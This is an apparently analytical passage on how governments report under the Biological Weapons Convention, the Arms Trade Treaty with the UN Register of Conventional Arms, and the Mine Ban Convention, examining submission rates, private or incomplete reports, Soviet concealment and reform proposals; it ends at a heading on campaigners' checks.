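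But compiling the report can benefit the government that does it. Many delegations said that doing so had taught them what biological research was going on in their own country and whom to call about it. Some had found gaps in their laws. A government gets these benefits even if nobody abroad reads its report, as long as it compiles it properly.

The interviewees worried that the reports were incomplete or inaccurate. Several thought that governments were unlikely to include anything incriminating or anything that outsiders could not already find. They also said that reports may contain honest errors because governments define "biodefence" differently, a translator chooses the wrong word, or a small ministry lacks the time to check what laboratories send it. No one is responsible for reviewing the reports and asking governments about discrepancies, so a reader who finds an error usually can't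 tell whether it was deliberate.

Public access is also restricted. All parties can read all the reports, but the public could read only 31 of the 104 submitted in 2023. In August 2025 the public share was 35 per cent. Several interviewees found this secrecy hard to understand, since the same governments publish similar or more sensitive information elsewhere, including in their reports under resolution 1540. Some governments may not know that their reports are restricted, having ticked a box years ago and never revisited the choice.

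The governments that do have access make little use of it. In late 2024, the support unit surveyed officials at a workshop for national contact points, who usually prepare the reports. Of the about 60 who answered, only 7 per cent said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, while 59 per cent said they never or hardly ever did. This is a serious weakness, because the reports are meant to reassure other governments. The sample was small. The respondents had also travelled to Geneva to discuss the subject, so other officials may read even less. But intelligence agencies and foreign ministries may have specialists who read more.

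Language is one obstacle. Governments may report in any of the UN's six official languages, and one interviewee recalled that translating every report by hand would cost about a million dollars a year, nearly half of the convention's budget. An electronic platform introduced in March 2024 offers machine translation, but according to Shearer and colleagues the translation works only for public reports, because the platform sends the text to an outside company's software. The support unit counts and distributes the reports, but has neither the staff nor the authority to analyse their contents.

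### The Soviet and Russian reports

The Soviet programme is the best test of the reports' accuracy, because outsiders eventually learned a good deal about what the reports left out. The Soviet Union was one of three depositary governments, which keep the convention's official text. After signing, it greatly expanded its biological weapons work, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

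Russia told the Working Group in August 2025 that it had taken part in the exchange every year since 1987, which would mean the Soviet Union never missed a year. The four topics of 1987 did not include past or present weapons programmes, so the Soviet government never had to answer a direct question about them. In its reports of the late 1980s, it deceived readers by omission and by giving peaceful or protective purposes for research institutes.

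The Soviet Union told its best-known lie outside the annual reports. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and repeated this to foreign governments and scientists during the 1980s. The cause was an accident at a military laboratory. In 1994 a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of it. The annual reports did not cover the outbreak, because it came eight years before the first exchange and the form on outbreaks covers only the previous year.

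Insiders exposed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work there. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites and saw equipment that was hard to explain as civilian, including chambers for testing aerosols. Their hosts denied any offensive purpose. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, went to the United States in 1992 and gave a much fuller account.

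By then the parties had added Form F, which asks about past offensive programmes, and Boris Yeltsin's government had admitted that one existed. In its 1992 Form F, Russia acknowledged an offensive programme that ran from 1946 to March 1992. This meant that the Soviet Union and then Russia had been in breach of the convention for the 17 years since it took effect, and it confirmed that every earlier Soviet report had left out a weapons programme that was still running.

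The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency judged Russia's 1992 declaration incomplete and in some areas misleading, and complained that the reports of the next few years added nothing new. Unlike the statements about Sverdlovsk, these were made in a confidence-building report. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to visit one another's sites, and teams went to several non-military ones before the arrangement collapsed in the mid-1990s. Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to these teams, so outsiders cannot tell how much the declaration omitted.

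The annual reports cannot settle the accusations that the United States and Russia still make against each other. The US State Department argues that Russia's reports since 1992 do not show whether it destroyed the programme or converted it to peaceful use, and since 2021 it has also assessed that Russia maintains an offensive programme. Russia denies this and accuses the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine and other countries, which the United States denies.

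The Soviet Union was hiding an unusually large weapons program, so its case is a poor basis for estimating how many of today's reports are false. Most parties have never been credibly accused of making biological weapons, and their reports are more likely to contain old information or omit laboratories. But the Soviet case does show that a government can report every year and still conceal exactly what the reports were meant to reveal. Defectors, visits and a change of government led to the corrections.

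### Simpler forms or more information

Most of the proposed remedies aim to increase the number of reports or make them more useful, and the two aims conflict. A shorter form is easier to fill in but gives the reader less information, while extra questions may cause some governments to give up. Japan, supported by Germany, Britain and Bhutan, advocates a step-by-step approach, in which a government starts with whatever forms it can manage and adds the rest in later years. This needs no new agreement because the convention already allows partial reports. It would raise the submission rate quickly but lower average completeness, at least at first. At the August 2025 session, some delegates insisted that partial reporting should be only a transition, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025).

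Electronic filing is less controversial but has done little so far. Only 30 of the 102 reports received by mid-August 2025 came through the new platform, and most of the others arrived as e-mail attachments. The platform reduces typing, but most of the work is finding out what happens in a country's laboratories. Some delegates warned that an online-only system would exclude governments that cannot use it.

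Training and advice seem more promising, and the disagreement is mainly about how to fund them. Bhutan told the Working Group that small states lack sustained technical capacity and that political will is not the main problem. In the support unit's workshop survey, 49 per cent of respondents said they needed at least some guidance to prepare a report. Donors pay for most of the training, and Feakes warned that the recent progress could reverse if they stopped. He suggested paying for some of it from the contributions that all parties owe. Iran preferred voluntary funding and online courses. The Working Group's Brazilian chair also preferred online courses, because holding classes in Geneva is expensive.

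Russia has proposed new questions about military biological work that a state carries out in other countries and about factories that make animal vaccines. It argues that the present forms don't cover such military work abroad, and this is a real gap. But several interviewees in the study by Shearer and colleagues thought the proposals were politically motivated, given Russia's accusations against the United States. They feared that the new questions would make ordinary scientific cooperation look sinister and discourage it, which would hurt poorer countries most. One interviewee would have liked the information in principle but expected Russia to use it for disinformation.

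Another proposal would let the support unit compile factual information from the reports, so that governments without analysts could see trends. Switzerland, Germany and Panama supported this in 2025. Iran wanted to exclude publicly available information from the compilation, which would prevent the unit from comparing a report with other evidence, such as a published paper from an undeclared laboratory. Bhutan asked for an analysis that would help governments learn without ranking their compliance. Shearer and colleagues heard a similar worry from people who favoured checking the reports, which was that some governments may stop sending them if questions feel like an audit.

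### A legal duty to report

A more drastic remedy would be to make the reports mandatory. Some delegates supported this in August 2025, partly because it would end the argument over what "politically binding" means. Some of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed also thought it could raise participation. Officials who need information from other ministries might get it more easily if they could cite a legal obligation. The support unit reports that many contact points have no legal authority to demand the information they need, although a national law could give them that authority without any change to the treaty.

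The Arms Trade Treaty's annual reports are compulsory, but their record gives reason to doubt that a legal duty would greatly improve reporting under the biological convention. Their submission rate for 2022 was 63 per cent by the Stimson Center's count, and their on-time rate was 35 per cent. The biological convention, which imposes no legal duty to report, had a submission rate of 60 per cent in 2024 and an on-time rate of about 35 per cent in 2025. The comparison is rough because the two treaties have different members and their reports cover different information, but a large effect from legal duty would probably still be visible.

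Several interviewees opposed a standalone legal duty to report, arguing that any new legal obligation should be part of a broader package that includes verification. Many governments share this concern. Algeria, Iran, Russia and the African Group told the Working Group that confidence-building reports cannot replace a binding system of verification. Algeria said the reports cannot resolve serious doubts about compliance because they are voluntary and unverifiable. Some delegations would rather spend the available time on verification than on improving the reporting forms.

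Switzerland replied that the two efforts support each other. Nobody knows whether or when the parties will agree on verification, so the reports will remain necessary in the meantime, and some might later become binding declarations. Others doubted that the present forms could serve as a model, because they lack the detail needed to assess compliance. Both points seem right. Inspectors would need declarations to compare with their findings, and those declarations would have to be considerably more specific than today's.

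The obstacle to verification is mostly political. The parties negotiated a legally binding protocol from the mid-1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks stopped. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement that nearly all the others want. CBW Events notes that without this rule the negotiating group could have continued its work, as several delegations wanted.

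### The Working Group in 2025 and 2026

The latest attempt began in 2022, when the ninth review conference set up a Working Group to propose ways of strengthening the convention, including its annual reports. The conference hoped for a result before the end of 2025, but the group did not produce one by then. That December, the parties could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure for their annual meeting. According to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), the meeting ended on the first of its three scheduled days, having settled little beyond the dates of the next year's meetings.

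In February 2026 the BWC Working Group could not agree whether a paragraph on improving the annual reports should list past proposals (CBW Events, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). The group did clearly agree that the next review conference, due in 2027, should set up another working group on compliance and verification. The United States wanted the new group to consider verification only for the articles that ban biological weapons and require states to destroy them, but many others wanted it to cover more.

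By the second day of the August 2026 session, the delegates had provisionally agreed to 90.6 per cent of the draft report's text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates how close they were to success, because it measures words and the delegates had left aside some of the hardest questions, including the role of consensus. No government is committed to any agreed paragraph unless all of them accept the whole report. Russia was still pressing for wording that would require the parties to consider its proposal on overseas military laboratories. The session ended on 21 August with only a brief procedural report, and the support unit circulated a seventh revision of the draft six days later, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December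 2026.

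## The Arms Trade Treaty and the UN Register of Conventional Arms

States that belong to the Arms Trade Treaty must report their exports and imports of conventional arms by 31 May each year. The UN General Assembly also asks every UN member to send nearly the same information to the UN Register of Conventional Arms by the same date, but this is voluntary. By late August 2026, governments had sent 70 treaty reports on their trade in 2025 and 72 reports to the Register. The treaty's submission rate was much higher, at 61 per cent against 37 per cent, because only 115 states owed a report, though one might still expect a higher rate from a legal duty.

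### The same data by duty and by request

The General Assembly created the Register in 1991, hoping that openness about arms purchases would build confidence between states and discourage destabilising build-ups. It covers seven categories of major weapon: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and their launchers. Since 2003 states have also been able to report small arms and light weapons, such as rifles, machine guns and portable missiles. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) asks states for reports each year. Its *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) quotes the resolution behind the request, which "calls upon" states to report and asks for nil reports too. A state with no arms trade can file a "rolling" nil return instead of a new one every year.

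The same resolution also asks for figures on military holdings and on weapons bought from domestic factories, but only from states "in a position to do so". Wezeman and Wezeman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found in *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures* that 70 states reported on 2022, but only 12 of them included their holdings and only four included their domestic purchases. The weaker wording is probably only part of the reason, since governments tend to be more secretive about their stocks than about their trade. As a result, states that import their tanks disclose more about them than states that build their own.

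The treaty took effect in December 2014, and the first annual reports were due in 2016. Under Article 13(3), each party "shall submit annually" a report on the previous calendar year. The report must cover small arms as well as the seven major categories. A party may report either authorised or actual transfers. It may also send the treaty's secretariat the same document it sends to the Register, if that document covers small arms. The treaty sets no penalty for missing a report. In practice the secretariat allows an extra week, so reports that arrive by 7 June count as on time.

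The public can read everything that states send to the Register. Under the treaty, a government can keep its report private.

### The Register's fall and recovery

In the early 2000s more than 110 states reported to the Register each year, according to Wezeman and Wezeman. That was nearly 60 per cent of the UN's membership of about 190, roughly the same as the treaty's reporting rate today. By 2021 the number had fallen to 41, the lowest ever.

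| Year of the trade | Reports to the Register | Share of UN members | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | More than 110 a year | Nearly 60% | Each year |
| 2020 | 41 | 21% | 2021 |
| 2021 | 56 | 29% | 2022 |
| 2022 | 70 | 36% | End of 2023 |
| 2023 | 72 | 37% | August 2026 |
| 2024 | 76 | 39% | August 2026 |
| 2025 | 72 | 37% | August 2026 |

(The first four rows use the counts of Wezeman and Wezeman, and the last three those of the treaty's secretariat.)

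*The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) when reporting was near its lowest level, counted 40 reports on 2021 by the end of August 2022 and warned that this would be a record low if no more came. Late reports have since raised the total for 2021 to 65. Late filing explains only part of the recovery, because 72 states had already reported on 2025 by 23 August 2026, nearly twice as many as at the same stage four years earlier.

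Wezeman and Wezeman link the rise in reporting in 2023 to special efforts by the disarmament office. Ten more states in the Americas reported that year than the year before. The United States resumed reporting after missing 2022 because of staffing problems. The office now runs yearly online workshops for officials, offers a practical guide in English, French and Spanish, and helps governments that ask.

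The treaty has also contributed reports to the Register. Since 2021, its recommended reporting form has had a box that lets a government pass its treaty report on to the Register. Governments ticked it on 31 of their reports for 2021 and on 41 of the 70 for 2025. Some of them would have reported to the Register anyway, but more than half of the latest Register total may come from reports that governments prepared because the treaty required them. The two counts are therefore no longer independent.

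The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) estimates that the Register captures around 90 per cent of the volume of the global arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. It notes that 175 states have reported at least once. UNIDIR found in 2022 that all 20 of the largest exporters of the previous decade had published their exports through the Register or the treaty, whereas only a handful published such information 30 years earlier. However, the reports miss a growing part of the trade, in which buyers assemble foreign weapons at home under licence.

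The estimate of 90 per cent now looks doubtful for some years. Russia, then the second-largest exporter, did not report on 2022. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett 2025), written for the Stimson Center, lists all 68 states that had reported to the Register on 2024 by 5 October 2025. The United States, Russia and France are not on the list, though they may have reported since. The United States is by far the world's largest exporter, so without its report the Register cannot have covered close to 90 per cent of that year's trade.

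Large importers are less open. Four of the ten largest in 2018–22 did not report to the Register for 2022. Saudi Arabia has never reported, Egypt has reported once, for 1992, and Qatar three times. Pakistan reported 22 times but stopped after 2015. The Register is meant to expose destabilising build-ups, but it lacks reports from several of the governments whose purchases their neighbours would most like to know about.

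### What the legal duty adds

The fairest test is to compare how the same governments treated the two systems. Of the 113 treaty parties that owed a report on 2024, 72 had sent it to the treaty's secretariat by 5 October 2025, which is 64 per cent. Of the same 113, 62 had reported to the Register, or 55 per cent. Fifty-seven did both, 15 reported only to the treaty and five only to the Register. (One of the 15, the State of Palestine, is not a UN member and cannot report to the Register.)

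On these figures, the legal duty raises reporting by about nine percentage points. The true effect is probably larger, because the tick-box increases the number of treaty parties that report to the Register. Outside the treaty, only six of about 80 UN members reported to the Register for 2024: Belarus, Israel, Kuwait, Thailand, Türkiye and Ukraine. The treaty doesn't account for all of the gap between parties and non-parties, since governments that don't mind publishing their arms trade are more likely to join.

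The five states that reported to the UN Register at its request but did not submit the report required by the Arms Trade Treaty are Estonia, Lebanon, Moldova, San Marino and Suriname. Lebanon and San Marino have never sent the treaty's secretariat an annual report, though San Marino has owed one for each of nine years. Both evidently have an official who can fill in such a form, so a lack of data can't fully explain their failure to report under the treaty.

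A legal duty may do more to keep reporting steady than to raise it. The Register's reporting rate has ranged from 21 per cent to nearly 60 per cent, though it has been voluntary throughout. The treaty's rate, measured at a similar point each year, was 54 per cent for 2020, the year of the Register's low, and has stayed within ten points of that since. Reporting under a voluntary system seems to depend more on whether anyone presses states for their reports. The evidence is weak, because the treaty has only a decade of reports and its members chose to join.

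The treaty's reporting duty adds even less to what the public can read. By 24 August 2022, states had filed 63 treaty reports on 2021, but 22 were private, leaving 41 public reports, one more than in the Register. In August 2026, about 49 of the 70 treaty reports on 2025 were public, compared with all 72 in the Register.

Some governments keep their report under the treaty private but publish one in the Register covering the same year's trade. Ten did so for 2024, including Brazil, China and Slovakia. A government might do this to hide its small arms figures, which the treaty requires it to report. That could explain China's choice, since its public report covered only exports of major weapons. It doesn't explain the choice of Brazil, which also published its small arms trade, or Cyprus, which publicly declared that it had no transfers. Stohl and Bramlett suggest that the two secretariats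 ask these governments for their reasons.

### Eleven years of treaty reports

A policy officer at the treaty's secretariat, Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, presented the latest figures to the parties on 27 August 2026.

| Year of the trade | Reports due | Received by August 2026 | Submission rate | Rate at the first conference | On time | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 53 | 87% | 72% | 49% | 8% |
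| 2016 | 75 | 59 | 79% | 63% | 41% | 12% |
| 2017 | 89 | 67 | 75% | 54% | 42% | 15% |
| 2018 | 92 | 72 | 78% | 60% | 50% | 22% |
| 2019 | 97 | 75 | 77% | Not given | 38% | 29% |
| 2020 | 105 | 79 | 75% | 54% | 44% | 35% |
| 2021 | 110 | 80 | 73% | 57% | 44% | 34% |
| 2022 | 110 | 80 | 73% | 58% | 35% | 33% |
| 2023 | 112 | 81 | 72% | 57% | 46% | 30% |
| 2024 | 113 | 78 | 69% | 64% | 44% | 31% |
| 2025 | 115 | 70 | 61% | 61% | 41% | 30% |

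(The private rate is a share of reports received. "First conference" means the parties' annual meeting in the August or September after the deadline.)

Official figures need checking too. The same slides put the submission rate for initial reports, the one-off accounts of a party's laws and controls, at 85 per cent, but their own totals, 94 reports out of 116, give 81 per cent. A year earlier, *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2025) correctly gave 82 per cent for 93 reports out of 113. The rate therefore fell by one point, although the published percentages show a rise of three. Parties are also supposed to update these reports when their controls change, but they have only ever submitted eight updates.

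The trend in on-time reporting depends on how the rate is calculated. The secretariat's 2025 slide divides on-time reports by reports received, and shows the rate rising from 57 per cent for 2015 to 69 per cent for 2024. The 2026 slide divides them by reports due, and shows the rate falling from 49 to 44 per cent for the same two years. Both calculations are correct, but under the first method the rate can rise because states that used to report late stop reporting.

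### Whether reporting is in steady decline

The submission rates in the table fall almost every year, from 87 per cent to 61. Late filing can exaggerate this decline, which many people have taken as a sign that compliance is steadily collapsing. For example, The Vibes' *Why UN Arms Trade Treaty is at risk of irrelevance*, a news article on the conference of August 2022, gives a drop from 84 per cent for 2015 to 52 per cent for 2021. Late reports have since closed much of that gap, raising the rate for 2021 to 73 per cent.

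Measuring the rate at the first conference removes most of this distortion. That rate fell from 72 per cent for 2015 to 54 per cent for 2017. Since then it has moved between 54 and 64 per cent with no downward trend, and the two highest rates after 2018 are the two most recent. The secretariat gives no figure for 2019, but Stohl and Bramlett report 54 per cent for about the same stage, which is within that range.

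Later counts are similar. After about nine months, 63 per cent of the reports had arrived for both 2022 and 2023. Nijs's *Status of Reporting* of March 2026 puts the figure for 2024 at 68 per cent. After a little over a year, the figure was 69 per cent for both 2023 and 2024. On-time reporting has also barely changed, averaging 44 per cent over the first five years and 42 per cent over the last five.

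So the decline was real, but it happened in the first three years. Part of it came from governments that reported once and then stopped. Bromund (2017), in *A Failing Reporting Card for the Arms Trade Treaty*, counted seven states that had reported on 2015 but not yet on 2016, and four that had reported on 2016 but not on 2015. The treaty was also gaining members quickly, and newer members are less likely to report. By October 2025, 44 of the 53 states that ever reported on 2015 (83 per cent) had reported on 2024, compared with 47 per cent of the other 60 states that owed a report. The first group excludes founding members that never reported on 2015, which raises its rate, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

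Some governments submit reports years late, often several at once. Between October 2024 and October 2025 governments sent 28 overdue reports, six of them from Guatemala. In the five months to August 2026 the Bahamas, Samoa and Seychelles sent 11 more, covering years as far back as 2017. A late report raises the submission rate as much as a punctual one. Late reports are useful to historians and show that the government now has someone working on the subject, but they arrive too late to be much help to neighbours who were worried about an arms build-up at the time.

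### Who does not report

By October 2025, 67 of the 113 parties had sent every annual report they owed, 23 had sent some, and 23 had never sent one. Of the 23 that had never reported, 17 were least developed countries, small island developing states or both. Twelve were in Africa and six in the Americas. Grenada, Guinea, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines each owed ten reports, one for every year since reporting began.

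Some of these countries probably buy few weapons and sell none, so their reports would be short. Their failure to report therefore matters less to anyone following the arms trade, but it is also harder to excuse. Poor and small countries can report on time. Benin, Lesotho, Madagascar, Senegal and Sierra Leone, all least developed countries, submitted their reports for 2024 on time, as did four small island states. The Stimson Center's *Understanding ATT Reporting Challenges* (2025) examines the obstacles the others face.

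Some governments that have failed to report do eventually start. The Bahamas and Guyana sent their first annual reports in 2025, nine years after their first deadline. The Central African Republic and Togo followed in 2026, according to Control Arms' *Transparency and Reporting* (2026), a statement to that year's conference by the coalition that campaigned for the treaty.

Wealthy governments with large export-licensing offices are also sometimes late. France and Austria had not reported on 2024 by October 2025, four months after the deadline, and both had also submitted their 2023 reports late. France is one of seven states the treaty community has named as "regional champions" to encourage others to report, and a lack of trained staff or data does not explain its delay. France, Austria, Estonia, Hungary, Kazakhstan and Moldova had submitted every other report they owed, so they are regular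 reporters who were late with this one.

Unlike France, China submitted its report for 2024 on time, but it kept the report private, so people outside the treaty learned nothing from it.

### What the reports leave out

Private reporting grew from 8 per cent of reports on 2015 to 35 per cent of those on 2020, and has since settled at slightly under a third. The Wilton Park meeting's finding of a consistent trend towards private reporting, published in January 2026, was therefore several years out of date for annual reports. Finland and Greece returned to public reporting in 2025, while Paraguay and Slovakia switched to private reporting. Ten of the 22 governments that reported privately on 2024 had never reported publicly.

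Even a public report may be incomplete, because Article 13(3) of the treaty lets governments leave out "commercially sensitive or national security information", and each government decides for itself what qualifies. In 15 of the 50 public reports on 2024 that Stohl and Bramlett read, governments acknowledged that they had withheld something. Sweden, for instance, marked the numbers, values or trading partners of several transfers as classified.

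At least five governments left information about weapons for Ukraine out of their reports. Poland omitted its donations altogether. The Netherlands listed the types of weapon it had sent, including F-16 combat aircraft, but not the quantities, and Belgium did the same for a type of air-to-air missile. Australia and Denmark left the number of items blank in some entries. These omissions are easy to defend, because full reports would help Russia estimate how many aircraft and other weapons Ukraine has. But they make the reports vaguest about some of the most important arms transfers of recent years.

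The reporting form has a box where governments can indicate that they have withheld information. In six of the 47 early reports on 2016, governments acknowledged leaving out sensitive information. Bromund thought it more telling that the other 41 reports contained no such acknowledgement. He offered no evidence that any of the 41 was incomplete, but outsiders cannot tell whether they were, as with missing nil reports.

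Some gaps in reporting have nothing to do with security. The United Kingdom reported no arms imports from 2015 to 2021, although the Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, ranked it among the ten largest importers of small arms in the late 2010s. It first reported small arms imports for 2024. Stohl and Bramlett still list the United Kingdom among the 67 states in full compliance, because they judge compliance by whether a report arrived. Iceland reports how many weapons it trades each year but names no partner countries. Four other governments named none of the countries that supplied their imports in 2024, and Botswana listed its suppliers as "various".

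Control Arms runs the ATT Monitor, which grades the reports every year. It found that 68 per cent of parties had reported on 2024 by its cut-off date, but only 23 per cent had sent a report detailed enough to be "meaningfully transparent". That is a third of the reports received, and about half of the public ones, which are the only ones outsiders can read and grade. The Monitor also found that more governments than the year before had broken their figures down by type of weapon and distinguished authorised transfers from actual ones.

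A good grade from the Monitor shows that a report is specific, but not that it is true.

### Comparing an exporter's report with an importer's

Arms trade reports can be checked for accuracy in a way that most self-reports cannot, because each sale has a seller and a buyer. If both report, outsiders can compare their accounts without inspectors, and a government that hides a sale risks exposure if its customer reports it.

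In practice the comparison often fails even when both governments are truthful. For 2024, Germany reported the small arms exports it had licensed, noting that a licence sets a maximum quantity and may run for more than a year. Switzerland reported the small arms that actually arrived. Suppose Germany licensed the sale of 1,000 rifles to Switzerland in 2024, and 600 crossed the border that year and 400 the next. For 2024, Germany would report 1,000 rifles and Switzerland would report 600.

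| Report on | Germany, as exporter | Switzerland, as importer |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,000 rifles | 600 rifles |
| 2025 | 0 rifles | 400 rifles |

The two reports disagree in both years, though neither contains an error. A reader who saw only the 2024 reports might suspect that 400 rifles had been diverted in transit to criminals or armed groups, which the treaty aims to prevent. If the Swiss buyer cancelled the last 400, the totals would never match.

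The Czech Republic leaves out imports from other members of the European Union because the exporting governments report them, so there is no Czech record to compare with the exporter's. Polish security rules might keep imports of major weapons out of Poland's report. Governments also sort weapons differently. Japan, for instance, lists its small arms by customs code instead of by the treaty's categories.

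The ATT Monitor attempted this comparison on a large scale, checking each of the 1,923 transfers between treaty parties that governments had reported for 2016 against the other side's report. According to the Heritage Foundation, which relayed the result in 2018, 172 transfers matched at least in part and only 31 matched exactly. The foundation concluded that 98.4 per cent of what the reports contain is "unreliable or unverifiable".

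The second adjective is fair, but the figure does not support the first. A mismatch can come from a lie or a clerical error, but it can just as easily arise because one state reported a licence and the other a delivery, or because a trading partner reported nothing. With so many innocent mismatches, a dishonest report would not stand out. The parties could fix part of this by all agreeing to report actual deliveries. However, the treaty lets them report either authorisations or deliveries, and licensing offices often know only what they have authorised.

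Entries in the Register can be checked against each other only when both the exporter and the importer report. Wezeman and Wezeman compared the American report for 2022 with other public records. The report listed 44 combat aircraft delivered to seven countries but left out at least 17 more, 12 of which had gone to Qatar. Qatar sent no report for that year, so comparing the Register's entries would not have revealed the omission. Deliberate concealment is unlikely because the deliveries were public elsewhere, but this also suggests that the Register is least able to catch an omission where no other source exists.

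### Critics and supporters

Bromund, then at the Heritage Foundation, argued in 2017 that the Arms Trade Treaty was failing by the standard its supporters had set for it, which was transparency. He accused them of counting reports while showing little interest in whether the contents were true. In a 2018 Heritage Foundation commentary, he added that the reports are too old to warn of a crisis. A report due at the end of May describes transfers that are between five and 17 months old. He also thought the legal duty pointless, because a government that wants to publish its arms trade can do so without a treaty, and a treaty will not change a government that is unwilling or unable to publish.

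The criticism about accuracy was partly out of date within a year, and Bromund acknowledged this when he credited the Monitor with comparing exports and imports. The criticism about age is correct, and more punctual reporting would do little to change that. Annual reports are a poor source of early warning, but over several years they can still show who is arming whom, and readers can use them to hold a government to its own account of what it sold.

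Supporters concede many of the other criticisms. Stohl and Bramlett call the reporting rates "far from comprehensive" for a legal obligation, and say that new members still struggle. But they argue that reporting has held steady even as cooperation between governments has become harder, with a core of states reporting reliably and a few others gradually starting to report. UNIDIR's researchers respond to the complaint that anyone can look up arms deals on a phone by arguing that only a government's own public account builds trust between states. This argument is plausible for public reports, but it doesn't support private ones.

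The disputed claim that a duty to report helps is easier to test now than in 2018. Bromund expected the treaty to work less well the closer it came to universal membership. He noted that the number of reports had fallen each year, from 51 for 2015 to 48 for 2017. Late reports have since raised those totals to 53 and 67. The number of states that owe a report has grown from 89 to 115 since he wrote, and the share that report by the first conference has risen from 54 to 61 per cent. Membership has brought in some governments that had never reported to anyone, but most of them still do not report on time or in enough detail for another government to check.

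## The Mine Ban Convention: annual reports checked by non-governmental researchers

The Mine Ban Convention makes annual reports compulsory, but seven months after the 2025 deadline only 79 of the 163 states that owed one (48 per cent) had sent it. The Biological Weapons Convention imposes no legal duty to report, yet 57 per cent of its parties had reported five months after its own deadline that year. Unlike the biological convention, the mine treaty has a network of campaigners that since 1999 has published its own findings on what governments do with mines, so outsiders can compare at least some of the reports with other evidence.

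### What states must report and who reads it

The treaty opened for signature in Ottawa in December 1997 and took effect in March 1999. It bans antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person touches or comes near them. Each party must destroy its stockpile within four years and clear its mined land within ten, though it may keep the minimum number of mines it needs for training and research. Article 7 requires each party to report to the UN Secretary-General within 180 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and to update the report by 30 April every year. The reports cover stockpiles, mined areas, the destruction of mines, and mines kept.

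Article 8 allows the parties to vote to send a fact-finding mission to a state they suspect of a breach, but the convention has no permanent inspectors. Small committees of member governments read the reports and comment on them. The committee on mine clearance, for example, asked Cambodia to distinguish land where it has confirmed mines from land where it only suspects them.

The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's committees can't compel anyone to answer. Its compliance committee has a mandate to "encourage" annual reports. Before the parties met in December 2025, the committee wrote to states that had missed reports and still had mines to clear, destroy or account for (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025). The treaty's president also holds a yearly workshop on reporting. The 2026 workshop was scheduled for an hour and a half in March (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, *Online Workshop*).

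In 2024 the parties adopted a five-year action plan and agreed to measure progress mainly from the annual reports, with those due in April 2025 as the baseline. More than half of those reports had not been submitted by the end of 2025.

### Almost every state has reported once

The figure of 79 comes from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025). By contrast, 163 of the 164 states that owed a first report had sent it by the end of 2025. That is 99 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for resolution 1540. The exception was Tuvalu, whose report had been due since August 2012.

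All 84 states that missed the 2025 report had therefore reported before. Some stopped very early. Antigua and Barbuda last reported in 2000, Barbados in 2003, Togo in 2004 and Vanuatu in 2008. Others, including Belarus, Benin and Chile, had reported as recently as 2024 and may simply have been late. A single year's count can't show how far or how quickly the annual reporting rate has fallen since the treaty's early days.

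The count has small errors. Zambia and Bolivia are on the progress report's list of states that reported in 2025, but their own entries give the latest report as 2023 for Zambia and 2019 for Bolivia. Cameroon is not among the 79 states listed, though it sent a report in 2025 that covered 2022 and 2023.

### Whether states stop when their work is done

States may stop reporting once they have nothing new to say, which could explain the missing reports. The progress report also lists each state's remaining duties. The table below groups the 163 states by those duties and shows how many in each group reported. Each state is counted once, in the first row that fits it.

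| What the state still has to do | Reports due | Received | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mined land | 34 | 26 | 76% |
| Account for mines it has kept | 43 | 23 | 53% |
| Assist survivors | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Confirm that its laws are adequate | 32 | 2 | 6% |
| Nothing except report | 49 | 24 | 49% |
| All | 163 | 79 | 48% |

States with mines left to clear report much more often than the rest, of which 41 per cent reported. States that have finished clearing fall in between, with 15 of the 31 (48 per cent) reporting in 2025. This supports the idea that states report less once they finish clearing, though following the same states over time would be a better test.

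But the 49 states whose only remaining duty was to report did so at about the average rate, so finishing the work cannot be the whole explanation. Of these, 17 of the 21 European states reported and only seven of the 28 others did, although all 49 had equally little to report. The European states presumably have more officials to write the reports, and perhaps more interest in being seen to support the treaty.

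The 6 per cent in the fourth row is partly circular, because these states are on the list for never having reported either passing a law against mines or finding their existing laws sufficient. A government with adequate laws could stay on the list for decades because it doesn't report them. If these 32 states are counted as having finished their work, the rate for finished states drops to 32 per cent, against 65 per cent for everyone else. How strong the explanation looks therefore depends on how one classifies states that have reported almost nothing.

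Another explanation is that attention to the treaty has faded. If so, states that finished clearing mines long ago should be less likely to report than those that finished recently. Of the 15 that finished before 2010, six reported in 2025, compared with nine of the 16 that finished later. This difference fits the explanation, but two more reports from the first group would have nearly closed the gap. Fading attention also doesn't easily explain why some states stopped reporting between 2000 and 2008, when the treaty was new and presumably got more attention than it does now.

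States that are still clearing mines have their own reasons to report, because most need foreign money and most need the other parties to extend their deadlines. Thirteen asked for an extension in 2025. Four of them (Burkina Faso, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia and Nigeria) had not sent an annual report, but their requests contained work plans and budgets for the remaining land. In all, eight states with mines to clear had not sent a report, so for half of them the other parties had lost less information than the submission rate suggests.

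### How campaigners check the figures

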